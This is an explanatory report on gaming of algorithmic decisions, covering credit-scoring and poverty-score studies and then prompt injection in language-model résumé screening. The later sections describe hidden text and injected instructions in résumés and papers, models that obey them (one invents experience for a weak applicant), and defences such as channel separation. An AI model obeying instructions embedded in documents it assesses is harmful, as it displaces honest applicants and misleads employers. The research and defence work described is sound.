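In some of the early weeks, a participant's pay didn't depend on what they did, which revealed their normal behaviour. In others, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Sometimes the rate was negative, so each call or text reduced the person's pay. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so differences in behaviour between the groups measure the effect of the money.

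People changed their behavior when the app paid them to. Each extra cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, 49 times the effect of an extra cent on the number of people they called during working hours. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, so chance could explain much of it. But taken together, the responses to payment were far too large to be due to chance.

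Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate a cost for each behaviour. They assumed that cost rises with the square of the change, so each extra text costs more than the one before. A person paid 1 cent per action then adds 1/*c* actions a week, where *c* is the cost parameter. The last column below applies this formula to the published estimates.

| Behaviour | Cost parameter *c* | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
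|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calling a different person in working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| Getting texts from a different person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Outgoing calls were less than half as costly to change as incoming calls, which depend on other people. The difference was tiny for texts, perhaps because people can easily ask a friend to text them.

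Simple measures were also easier to change than complex ones. The cost parameter for how much a person's texting varied from day to day was 92, over 2,000 times the parameter for sending a text. Part of this gap comes from the units, because raising the variation measure by one unit can take many texts.

Gaming ability also varied between people. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average than others, so most of the variation came from things the researchers couldn't observe.

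The cost model fits imperfectly. People changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the payment, as the model's squared costs imply, but they responded less to negative rates than to positive ones. The model also treats each behaviour separately, although paying people for missed incoming calls made them send more texts, possibly to ask their friends to call. Most such side effects were too small to measure reliably, and the researchers set them all to zero.

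A lender might prefer a cheaper way to learn these costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online survey workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In the model's forecasts, a rule built on the guesses still captured about four fifths of the improvement expected from the measured costs when predicting income, but none when predicting intelligence. Nobody used the survey-based rules to pay people, so these forecasts were not tested.

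### From costs to a decision rule

The researchers then used the costs to design rules that allow for gaming. Suppose a rule pays α + β*x* for a behaviour *x*, and a person would naturally choose *x*₀. Moving to *x* costs them ½(*c*/γ)(*x* − *x*₀)², where γ is the person's gaming ability, which is 1 for an average person and higher for someone who finds changes easier. Each further unit earns β and costs (*c*/γ)(*x* − *x*₀), so the person stops when the two are equal, at

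*x* = *x*₀ + γβ/*c*

Changing the behaviour by γβ/*c* adds γβ²/*c* to the person's score. Halving the weight β cuts this inflation by three quarters, because people change the behaviour half as much and each unit of change counts half as much.

The *strategy-robust* estimator chooses the α and β that will best predict the outcome *y* after people respond. With several features, it solves

minimise over α and **β**: E[ ( *y* − α − **β**′(**x**₀ + *C*⁻¹**β**) )² ]

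where **β** and **x**₀ list the weights and natural behaviours, and *C* is a table of the person's costs. The term *C*⁻¹**β** is the amount of gaming that the rule will cause. It is the only difference from ordinary regression, and it disappears when costs are very high.

The 2023 revision of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) explains that if gaming were equally hard for everyone, the decider could subtract the inflation by changing only the constant α. The weights shrink because some people are better at gaming than others and the decider can't see who they are.

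In an invented example, *y* equals 1.6 times the first feature plus 1.5 times the second, plus noise. The features are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The cost parameter is 1 for the first feature and 4 for the second. A third of people never game, and the rest have a gaming ability of 1.5, so average gaming ability is 1 and its variance, *v*, is 0.5. Gaming ability is unrelated to anything else about a person.

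The average inflation is *Q* = β₁²/1 + β₂²/4. Once the constant corrects for this average, the expected squared error, leaving out the noise, is

(1.6 − β₁)² + (1.5 − β₂)² + *vQ*²

The first two terms are the loss from moving away from the best weights for natural behaviour. The last is the loss from not knowing who gamed and who didn't. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

βⱼ = *b*ⱼ / (1 + 2*vQ*/*c*ⱼ)

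where *b*ⱼ is the ordinary regression weight. The solution is β₁ = 0.8 and β₂ = 1.2, with *Q* = 1. The cheaper feature loses half its weight and the more expensive one loses a fifth, so the feature that mattered more in the ordinary rule now matters less.

| Rule | Weights | Squared error if nobody games | Squared error if people game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.6 and 1.5 | 0 | 14.6 |
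| The same weights, with the constant corrected | 1.6 and 1.5 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A rule designed to resist gaming is worse if nobody games, so a decider should use it only if it expects people to game. A feature that is easy to change can also deserve more weight if the people who find it easy to change are mostly those the decider wants to select. A high value is then evidence in their favour even when they have inflated it.

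The rules for income in Kenya changed in the same way as those in the example. The ordinary rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and added 0.625 cents for each call made and a small amount for texts received. The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent by 73% but the weight on calls by only 13%. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

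### What happened when people saw the rule

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as a particular type of person, such as a high earner. Other targets included intelligence, marriage and technical skill. The researchers randomized each person's target, whether an ordinary or a robust rule set their pay, and whether they saw the rule. Those who saw it got every weight in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The rest knew only the target and the maximum reward. Each rule used at most three features to keep it simple.

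People who didn't see the rule often guessed wrong. Compared with unpaid weeks, those rewarded for looking like high earners made about five fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, and both changes would lower their pay. With the same target, those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. Each of these estimates is too uncertain on its own to rule out chance. Across all targets, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the rule, compared with 38.5% when they didn't.

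Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by how far each payment was from what the person should have received, given their actual income or other target characteristic. The figures below are root mean squared errors averaged over all targets. This measure gives large mistakes extra weight.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error with normal behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
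| Actual error, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. A decider that switched to the robust rule when disclosing would have an error only 9.3% higher than with the secret ordinary rule. Switching removed 59% of the increase in error, although the exact share is uncertain because its standard error is 18.7 points. For a decider that already used the robust rule, disclosure would raise error slightly more, by about 11%, because the robust rule had a slightly lower error than the ordinary rule when both were secret.

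These percentages have changed between versions of the paper. The 2020 version reported a loss from disclosure of 23% with ordinary rules and about 8% with robust ones. In the 2023 revision, Björkegren and colleagues reported 17% and 6%, and put the loss from moving from the best secret rule to the best open one at under 8%. The 2025 figures are the latest available in full, but the variation between versions is a reason not to rely on any of them to the nearest percentage point.

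The results also depend on the measure of error. The researchers had planned to report mean squared error but switched to its square root because the root is in dollars. On the original measure, disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rule by 51%, and disclosure combined with the robust rule raised it by 19%. The robust rule still removes most of the increase, but the increase looks twice as large as it does with the square root.

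The model of costs predicted the robust rule's error after disclosure well, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. But it greatly overestimated the damage people would do by gaming the ordinary rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. A lender that relied on such a forecast could decide to keep its rule secret when disclosing it would do only modest harm.

Björkegren and colleagues also used the income and intelligence data to simulate two common alternatives to their method. Leaving out the features that were easiest to change made the rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because those features still carried useful information. An ordinary rule retrained on gamed data performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually performed worse than a rule that was never retrained.

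### Why the cost in Kenya may not apply elsewhere

The choice of targets probably made disclosure look more harmful than it usually is. After registering their study plan, Björkegren and colleagues added a preference for targets whose ordinary and robust rules differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. The three-feature limit and the calculator also made the disclosed rules unusually easy to exploit. A bank that published a model with 200 features would give applicants much less practical help in gaming it.

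For income alone, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by less than 4%, and the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance. The phone data explained under 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even before any gaming, rules for these two targets were hardly better than paying everybody the same amount. Gaming could reduce accuracy more in a credit model that predicted better to begin with.

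The stakes were small. Payments under disclosed rules averaged $3.54 to $3.96, close to the $4.80 typical of digital loans in Kenya at the time but far below a mortgage. Larger rewards would justify more effort and might create a market for advice on how to pass. But borrowers may have less reason to game a lender, because they have to repay the loan, whereas participants kept their payments.

The conditions favoured secrecy because each challenge lasted only a week and nobody received a secret challenge after seeing the rule for the same target. The man with 30 SIM cards needed several months. Customers of a lender that used the same secret rule for years would have far longer to learn it, so the gap in gaming between secret and disclosed rules could narrow even without disclosure.

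People also had to change what they did, not just claim to have made more calls, because the app recorded their behaviour directly. Overstating assets on an ordinary loan application takes much less effort than making 14 extra phone calls, so disclosure could lead to more gaming there unless the lender checks.

In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers assumed that calling more doesn't raise anyone's income, so they counted every change in behaviour as gaming. When a feature causes the outcome, some people who see the rule may respond by improving the outcome itself, a benefit of disclosure that the experiment couldn't measure. The experiment also compared full disclosure with almost none, so it can't show how much gaming would result if a lender named its features but hid the weights, as Cofone and Strandburg suggest.

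### A leaked formula in Colombia

Colombia calculated poverty scores from a household survey and gave low-scoring families access to social programmes, including subsidised health insurance. In cities, the usual limit was 47 points. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover studied the scores recorded over about a decade, during which local officials obtained the formula.

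Camacho and Conover looked at how many households had each score. If everyone answers honestly and interviewers record the answers accurately, the numbers should change smoothly from one score to the next. A cluster of households just inside the eligibility limit, with a sudden drop just beyond it, suggests that somebody has adjusted the answers. They found that such a drop appeared exactly at the limit around the time officials learned the formula. It was larger in towns with closely fought mayoral elections, where politicians had more to gain from handing out benefits.

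This was a comparison over time, so other changes in the same years could have contributed. But it is hard to think of another reason for a sudden drop at exactly the limit, because nobody could aim for the limit without knowing how the answers produced a score. Secrecy had not prevented all manipulation either, since some politicians had timed the interviews to suit local elections before the formula became known.

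The Colombian case is more worrying for supporters of disclosure than the Kenyan one. A participant in Kenya could use the rule only to change their own behaviour for a week, while an official in Colombia with the formula could bring many families under the limit by writing down different answers. However, the formula went to the people who administered the survey, which is different from telling each family how its score was calculated. A government could keep the weights from its interviewers, or have others repeat some of the interviews, and still explain each decision to the family concerned.

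### A new question in Indonesia

Governments also reveal something about their rules through the questions they ask. In *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2018), Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sumarto describe a national experiment in Indonesia, where the government used a census of possessions in 25 million households to decide who was poor enough for help. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards.

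In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere. The difference later faded. Television sales and actual ownership of SIM cards did not fall, so people seem to have hidden televisions from the interviewers rather than gone without them.

Households responded this way without the government publishing a formula. A household asked about its television could guess that owning one might count against it, which supports Cofone and Strandburg's argument that disclosure adds little when people can already infer which features matter. But the experiment varied only whether the government asked the question, not whether households knew the weights. The change in answers also faded in a later survey, and it may not be a good guide to what people would say when benefits were directly at stake.

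### What a lender would have to test

The three studies support the claim that disclosure can increase gaming, but they don't show that it always makes a rule useless. The harm seems to depend heavily on who learns the rule and what they must do to exploit it. Officials in Colombia could record false answers, and households in Indonesia could fail to report a television. People in Kenya had to change how they used their phones, and a rule designed to account for such changes lost less than half as much accuracy when disclosed as an ordinary rule did.

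None of the studies shows how disclosure affects a lender's losses. A lender could test this by randomly assigning its regions to three groups. Applicants in the first group would get only the explanation the law requires, those in the second would also learn which features count, and those in the third would learn both the features and their weights. Assigning whole regions would make it less likely that applicants share what they learn with people in another group. The lender could also check a random share of applications in each region more closely, to measure how much checking reduces the gaming that disclosure causes.

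The trial should run for at least a year, so that people have time to work out the secret rule and some loans come due. The lender would also need to accept a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, because it otherwise sees repayment only from people it approves and can't tell how many good borrowers it turned away. It should check incomes and savings again later, since an applicant who really saved more after reading the rule has improved their finances rather than gamed the rule.

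Such a trial needs a large lender. Detecting a rise in defaults from 10% to 12% at the usual statistical standards would take about 3,800 loans in each group if the lender assigned applicants individually, and more if it assigned whole regions. If defaults rose only where applicants knew the weights, the lender could disclose which features it uses but keep their weights secret. If defaults had risen just as much by the end of the year in the group that wasn't told the weights, secrecy would only have delayed the gaming.

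## Whether gaming changes the decisions of language models

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applications. The model reads each résumé alongside the job description and returns a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Some applicants respond by adding text that the software can read but a recruiter can't see. Researchers have counted how often this happens and tested its effect on models in experiments, but they have not yet measured its effect on real hiring decisions.

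### Why free text is easier to game

A loan form has a fixed number of boxes, and the applicant controls only some of what the lender's model uses, whereas a job applicant controls every word of a résumé. Trying each word from a 20,000-word vocabulary in each position of a 500-word résumé would take an auditor 10 million runs, compared with 300 in the earlier example with 30 features. Those runs still wouldn't test the effect of adding whole new sentences. The employer can check a degree with the university, but can't easily check most of the phrases describing an applicant's past work.

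Free text also lets applicants address the model directly. A loan form rejects a sentence typed into the assets box, but a language model usually receives the employer's instructions, the job description and the résumé as one piece of text, so it may also follow instructions that an applicant puts in the résumé. Text that exploits this is called *prompt injection*, though researchers now use the term for two different things.

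*Data injection* adds claimed facts, such as skills, for a machine to read. It is ordinary feature gaming and works on a simple keyword counter as well as on a language model. *Instruction injection* tells the model what to conclude. An applicant who uses it is trying to change the decision rule itself, which overstating assets cannot do.

Applicants usually hide both kinds from human readers. A PDF stores its words separately from their appearance on the page, so software can extract words that a person can't see. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a tool for finding such text, traces the threat to March 2023. The researcher Riedl had put invisible text on his web page, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then gave false information about him. Later that year, news media reported that job applicants were doing something similar.

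### How many résumés contain hidden text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by examining 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

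They built two detectors. The first uses rules about appearance to pick out text that is tiny, is close to the background colour or leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then reads only those pieces and judges whether somebody hid them on purpose or they are accidents, such as the remains of a watermark. The second detector uses a model that can read images to look for words that appear in the extracted text but not in pictures of the pages.

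Both detectors gave a result for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Appearance rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The appearance rules had a precision of 86.1% ((517 + 0.6 × 276) / 793), and the image comparison had a precision of 92.7% ((517 + 41) / 602). Zhang and colleagues still used the appearance rules for the full count, because the image comparison took 18 times as long and cost 134 times as much.

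That detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound, but the true number could be lower. Among the 62,029 résumés, about 110 of the detector's 793 flags were false alarms, and it missed 41 cases that the image comparison caught. Correcting for both gives about 724 cases, slightly fewer than the detector flagged. But there could also be cases that both detectors missed. A sample of 100 résumés that neither had flagged contained none, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among all such résumés, or roughly 1,800 more cases. The true rate among the 62,029 résumés could be anywhere from about 1% to about 4%.

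More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained data injection, usually a hidden list of skills. Others repeated the requirements from the job advertisement, or described jobs and certificates. Instructions to the model appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 4.3% in the older one. That is about 140 files, or one résumé in 1,400.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that data injection may be more reliable than injecting instructions. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and experience, then match keywords. An instruction may get lost in the sorting, while keywords still get counted. They didn't test this explanation. Habit may also play a part, since their data include hidden keywords from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) describes how applicants used to paste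 whole job descriptions in invisible text to get past keyword counters. Much of what is now called prompt injection is therefore an older trick that wasn't designed for language models.

#### Whether the practice is growing

The abstract of the hireEZ study states that hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the results in the body of the paper differ. In the older collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

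*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University press release, describes a rapidly accelerating trend, with a sevenfold rise in the number of résumés containing hidden text between July 2024 and November 2025. The researchers estimated this number by multiplying the rate of hidden text by the total number of résumés. If the rate fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, the total must have grown about tenfold. Recruiters received more résumés with hidden text mostly because they received more résumés overall.

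The release also describes the 1% of résumés as containing concealed instructions, but over 90% of them contained none. Chen, one of the researchers, says in the release that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it had hidden text in it.

#### Why industry figures are higher

In a survey of 1,200 US job seekers by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, 41% admitted using hidden text designed to get past AI filters, and 52% of the others were considering it. News reports often cite the 41% figure. Fortune (2025) repeats it and adds that 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively. That 65% also includes managers who caught applicants reading from AI-written scripts in interviews or appearing as deepfakes, so it isn't a measure of hidden text.

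The survey counted people, while Zhang and colleagues counted files. Someone who hid text in one of 50 applications would count as a user of hidden text in the survey, but only one of their 50 files would contain it. If the 41% and the 1% described the same population, people who had used hidden text would have put it in only about one in 41 of their applications. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question, or counted any use of AI to tailor a résumé.

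A third figure, also based on files, comes from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. It told the *New York Times* that it detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Interview Guys' careers blog post *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*. Accidental hidden text could explain part of the gap between 10% and 1%, but probably not all of it, because only about 2% of résumés in the hireEZ data had any text that the appearance rules found suspicious enough to pass to the language model. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the applicants or in the method of detection.

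### What added text does in experiments

Zhang and colleagues had no records of who got an interview, and they chose not to test live screening systems because the tests might harm real applicants. The evidence on whether added text changes a model's decisions comes from experiments with invented résumés.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on ranking ten applicants for an IT support job. One résumé had an added sentence that either praised the applicant in general terms or instructed the model to rank the applicant above the others. In one set of tests, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In another, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places gained by the applicant with the added sentence.

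| Added sentence and applicant | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, all equally qualified | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Instruction, all equally qualified | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Praise, less experienced applicant in a mixed group | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction, less experienced applicant in a mixed group | 6.5 | 2.6 |

These gains are larger than they look. Ten equally qualified applicants have an average starting place of 5.5, so an applicant can gain at most 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, one sentence gained an applicant nearly that much. In the mixed group, the average starting place of the less experienced applicants can't be worse than 8, the average if the model ranked all five below the others. A gain of 6.5 places therefore puts the applicant in place 1.5 or better on average. With this model and an instruction, weaker applicants usually outranked stronger ones, though Baxi and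 colleagues write that this can happen "occasionally".

#### What happens when many applicants do it

The benefit shrank as more applicants added the sentence. With DeepSeek and equally qualified applicants, hardly anyone gained once about eight in ten had added it. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because only one applicant can be ranked first. Suppose *k* of ten equally qualified applicants add the sentence and take the top *k* places. On average, each of them gains (10 − *k*)/2 places and each of the others loses *k*/2. A single applicant who adds it therefore gains 4.5 places on average, but if eight add it, each gains an average of only one place and the other two lose an average of four each.

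The collapse therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped responding to the text. It also doesn't help honest applicants much, because they lose more as the practice spreads. An employer that interviews everyone above a certain score, instead of the top few, might see no collapse, because one applicant's higher score doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of an interview.

Baxi and colleagues tested only one job, one group size and two models, one of which, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024. They also defined prompt injection as text that adds no new qualifications, so they didn't test the hidden skill lists that make up most real cases.

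#### Instructions and false qualifications in newer models

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models with openly available weights. They added text at the top, middle or end of a résumé. The text either demanded a favourable decision, claimed that a manager had approved an exception, or asked the model to accept weaker evidence than the job required. Without any protection, three of the four models frequently complied, and Roy and colleagues put the risk at about 96%. Newer models are therefore not safe by default when an employer passes them a résumé without protection.

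Another part of Roy and colleagues' study suggests the effect of false qualifications, although they didn't test hidden keywords. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement and then made versions with the evidence for up to three requirements removed. To the model, the complete résumé is the same as an incomplete one whose owner has falsely filled the gaps, so comparing results for the complete and incomplete versions shows the effect of up to three false claims.

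| Model | Jobs where three claims raised the score | Jobs where they raised the chance of a shortlist recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The claims nearly always raised the score but often left the recommendation unchanged, partly because some models already shortlisted people who lacked the requirements. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted every version every time. Falsely claiming a qualification doesn't help an applicant whom the model would shortlist without it, but it would help if the employer set its own threshold between those two scores.

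This comparison is indirect because the qualifications appeared in full sentences about past work, whereas most hidden text is a list of keywords, and a bare list may influence a model less. The résumés were also all synthetic.

#### Models that reason before they answer

In a test by Wirth, hidden instructions in a résumé changed a language model's hiring recommendation even when the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Wirth compared a standard version of Qwen 3 30B with a version that reasons in this way. Both chose the best of three applicants for a data science job when the résumés contained no hidden instructions. When he added them to the résumé of the weakest applicant, a supermarket cashier with a business degree, both versions recommended the cashier.

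The standard version invented experience with a programming language, which a recruiter could discover by checking the résumé. The reasoning version argued that a native German speaker would fit in better at a company in Mannheim, which is harder to disprove. When Wirth used more elaborate instructions, including one to present a poor grade as a strength, the reasoning version followed that one too, but a phrase in its letter revealed what it was doing. The standard version ignored that instruction. Wirth studied one family of models and didn't measure how often any of this happens, so the study shows that reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model, but not that it makes a model more vulnerable.

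Roy and colleagues found some evidence that employers could spot such cases. They examined 2,191 pairs of assessments with and without an attempted manipulation, including attempts by the employer's own staff. The decision flipped in 93 pairs, and in every one the model's assessment or stated reasons had a new fault, such as marking a missing qualification as present. When the decision stayed the same, a new fault appeared in only 8 of 2,098 pairs. An employer that asks the model to assess each qualification separately can check the answers against the résumé.

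### Résumés written by the screener's own model

Applicants can also influence a language model through the style of visible text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its text. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human one.

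Most of the models strongly favored their own summaries. Xu and colleagues measure this bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the other. After adjusting for length, tone and other signs of quality, they found a bias of 67% to 82% across the major models, which means that the models chose their own summaries about 84% to 91% of the time. The University of Maryland's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) calls the 67% to 82% figures "self-preference rates", which readers could mistake for how often the models chose their own summaries.

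Some of this may be a preference for machine-written text in general, since GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no consistent preference for their own text over that of other models. An applicant assessed by one of these two models might gain from using any good language model, without knowing which one the employer uses. DeepSeek-V3, however, favoured its own summaries by 69% over LLaMA's and by 28% over GPT-4o's.

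Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If applicants who wrote their own had a 10% chance, those who used the model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

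Rewriting a summary takes little effort and doesn't change the applicant's qualifications, so style is a gameable feature here, except in jobs where writing well is part of the work. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because the models were given only the two summaries and no job description, which left little except style to compare. Wording will probably matter less when a model is also shown that one applicant has ten years of relevant experience and the other has two.

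Telling the model to ignore who or what had written the résumé and judge only its content reduced the bias. So did letting several models vote, including smaller ones that are worse at recognising their own text. Together, these simple methods cut the bias by between 17% and 63%, depending on the model. Even with the largest cut, a bias of 80% would still be about 30%, which means the model would choose its own summary about 65% of the time.

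### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Researchers, like job applicants, sometimes write for a machine that may judge them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report in *Nature* about researchers who had hidden instructions in their papers to influence peer review, in case the reviewers used language models. *PhantomLint* also found hidden prompts in papers, but one was meant to reveal whether a reviewer had used a language model to help write the review. Unlike the instructions meant to influence reviews, that prompt isn't gaming, because it does nothing for the paper's score. A detector that only looks for invisible text would flag both kinds, so somebody has to read the text before accusing the author.

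### Defences and what they leave open

Software that looks for suspicious wording is bad at finding hidden text in résumés. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two detectors found only 7 and 5. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 résumés. Wording is a poor signal because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. Comparing the text a person sees with the text software extracts works better because it doesn't depend on the wording.

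The comparison still flags some résumés wrongly. At a precision of 86.1%, an employer that automatically rejected every flagged résumé would reject about one applicant without deliberately hidden text for every six with it. Some of the six may have got the text from a template. It is safer to delete the hidden text and assess the rest as usual, or to send the file to a recruiter. An employer could also avoid accusing anyone by giving the model only the text that appears on the page.

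*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines this with *channel separation*, which marks the résumé off from the employer's instructions and tells the model to treat everything inside the marks as information about the applicant. The paper tests the defence on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained instructions. The table shows how many of the 72 attacks still worked.

| Protection | Attacks that still worked |
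|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting phrases that look like instructions | 61.1% |
| Deleting text that doesn't appear on the page | 33.3% |
| All filters, including one for disguised characters | 16.7% |
| Channel separation alone | 0% |

The last figure comes from tests of a simple program, not a language model. Barach built this screener to follow every instruction outside the marks and none inside them, so separation was certain to succeed. He acknowledges this and expects some attacks to get past separation with a real model. He still concludes from the results that separation beats filtering, but that ranking also depends on how he built the screener. The tests do show that filters miss instructions with unfamiliar wording.

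Roy and colleagues tested ways to separate the résumé from the model's instructions. They first warned the model that the résumé is not a source of instructions, then combined the warning with one of three changes: marks around the résumé, a special character in place of every space, or an encoding of the whole text. Their introduction reports that such measures cut the risk from about 96% to below 6%, but the detailed results vary by model. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS. When the spaces were replaced, MiniMax and DeepSeek followed the embedded instructions much less often, but Nemotron continued to follow them. An employer therefore has to test these measures on the model it uses, and test them again when it changes models.

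Staff can also add instructions. When someone without permission asked the models to waive a requirement and shortlist an applicant, the models complied 65% of the time. The rate fell to 6% when the employer's instructions stated who could change the rules, and fell further when the system also marked the request as coming from a user.

Hidden text gives an applicant away, but any recruiter who opens the file can read visible text. In Barach's tests, the detector missed only four of the 72 documents, and all four had the instruction in plain view. These risks protect employers against instructions but not against false claims. A recruiter has no reason to suspect a visible claim to know a programming language, and channel separation lets it through because the model should assess such information. The employer has to verify the claim, for example with a skills test or a call to a former employer.

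Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on free-form self-description and looking more closely at applicants near the threshold. Asking every applicant the same specific questions would help with the first recommendation. It would also make part of the résumé more like a form again, with fewer inputs to check.

### How to measure the effect on real decisions

A recruitment company could measure the effect of hidden text without putting any applicant at risk. It could copy each résumé that its detector has already flagged, delete the hidden text from the copy, and run both versions through its complete screening system, including the software that extracts the text and sorts it into fields. It would not use the results in hiring. The difference between the two decisions would be the effect of the hidden text on that applicant.

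Language models can give different answers to the same file, so the company should also run each original twice and count how often the decision changes by chance. With 2,030 flagged résumés, it could measure a 5% effect to within about one percentage point. It would need to report data injection and instruction injection separately. The 140 or so résumés with instructions are too few for a precise result, so the researchers would also have to add instructions to copies of ordinary résumés. They could use more copies to test visible false claims and summaries rewritten by a language model.

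Recruiters often make the final decision, as Kingery says they do at hireEZ, so the second stage should include them. Some recruiters would see the shortlist produced from the original files and others the shortlist produced from the cleaned ones, and the researchers would record whom they chose to interview. If a recruiter reads the résumé of an applicant whom gaming put on the shortlist and rejects it, the gaming has wasted the recruiter's time without getting anyone a job. It may still have kept a better applicant off the shortlist, so the researchers should count the displaced applicants too.

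If deleting hidden text changed hardly any decisions beyond those that change by chance, employers could delete it from the files and stop worrying about it. If hidden skills changed many decisions and instructions changed few, employers should spend money on verifying skills rather than defending against prompt injection. If instructions still worked after channel separation, employers would need a different model, or would have to stop letting a model that reads free text decide whom to reject.
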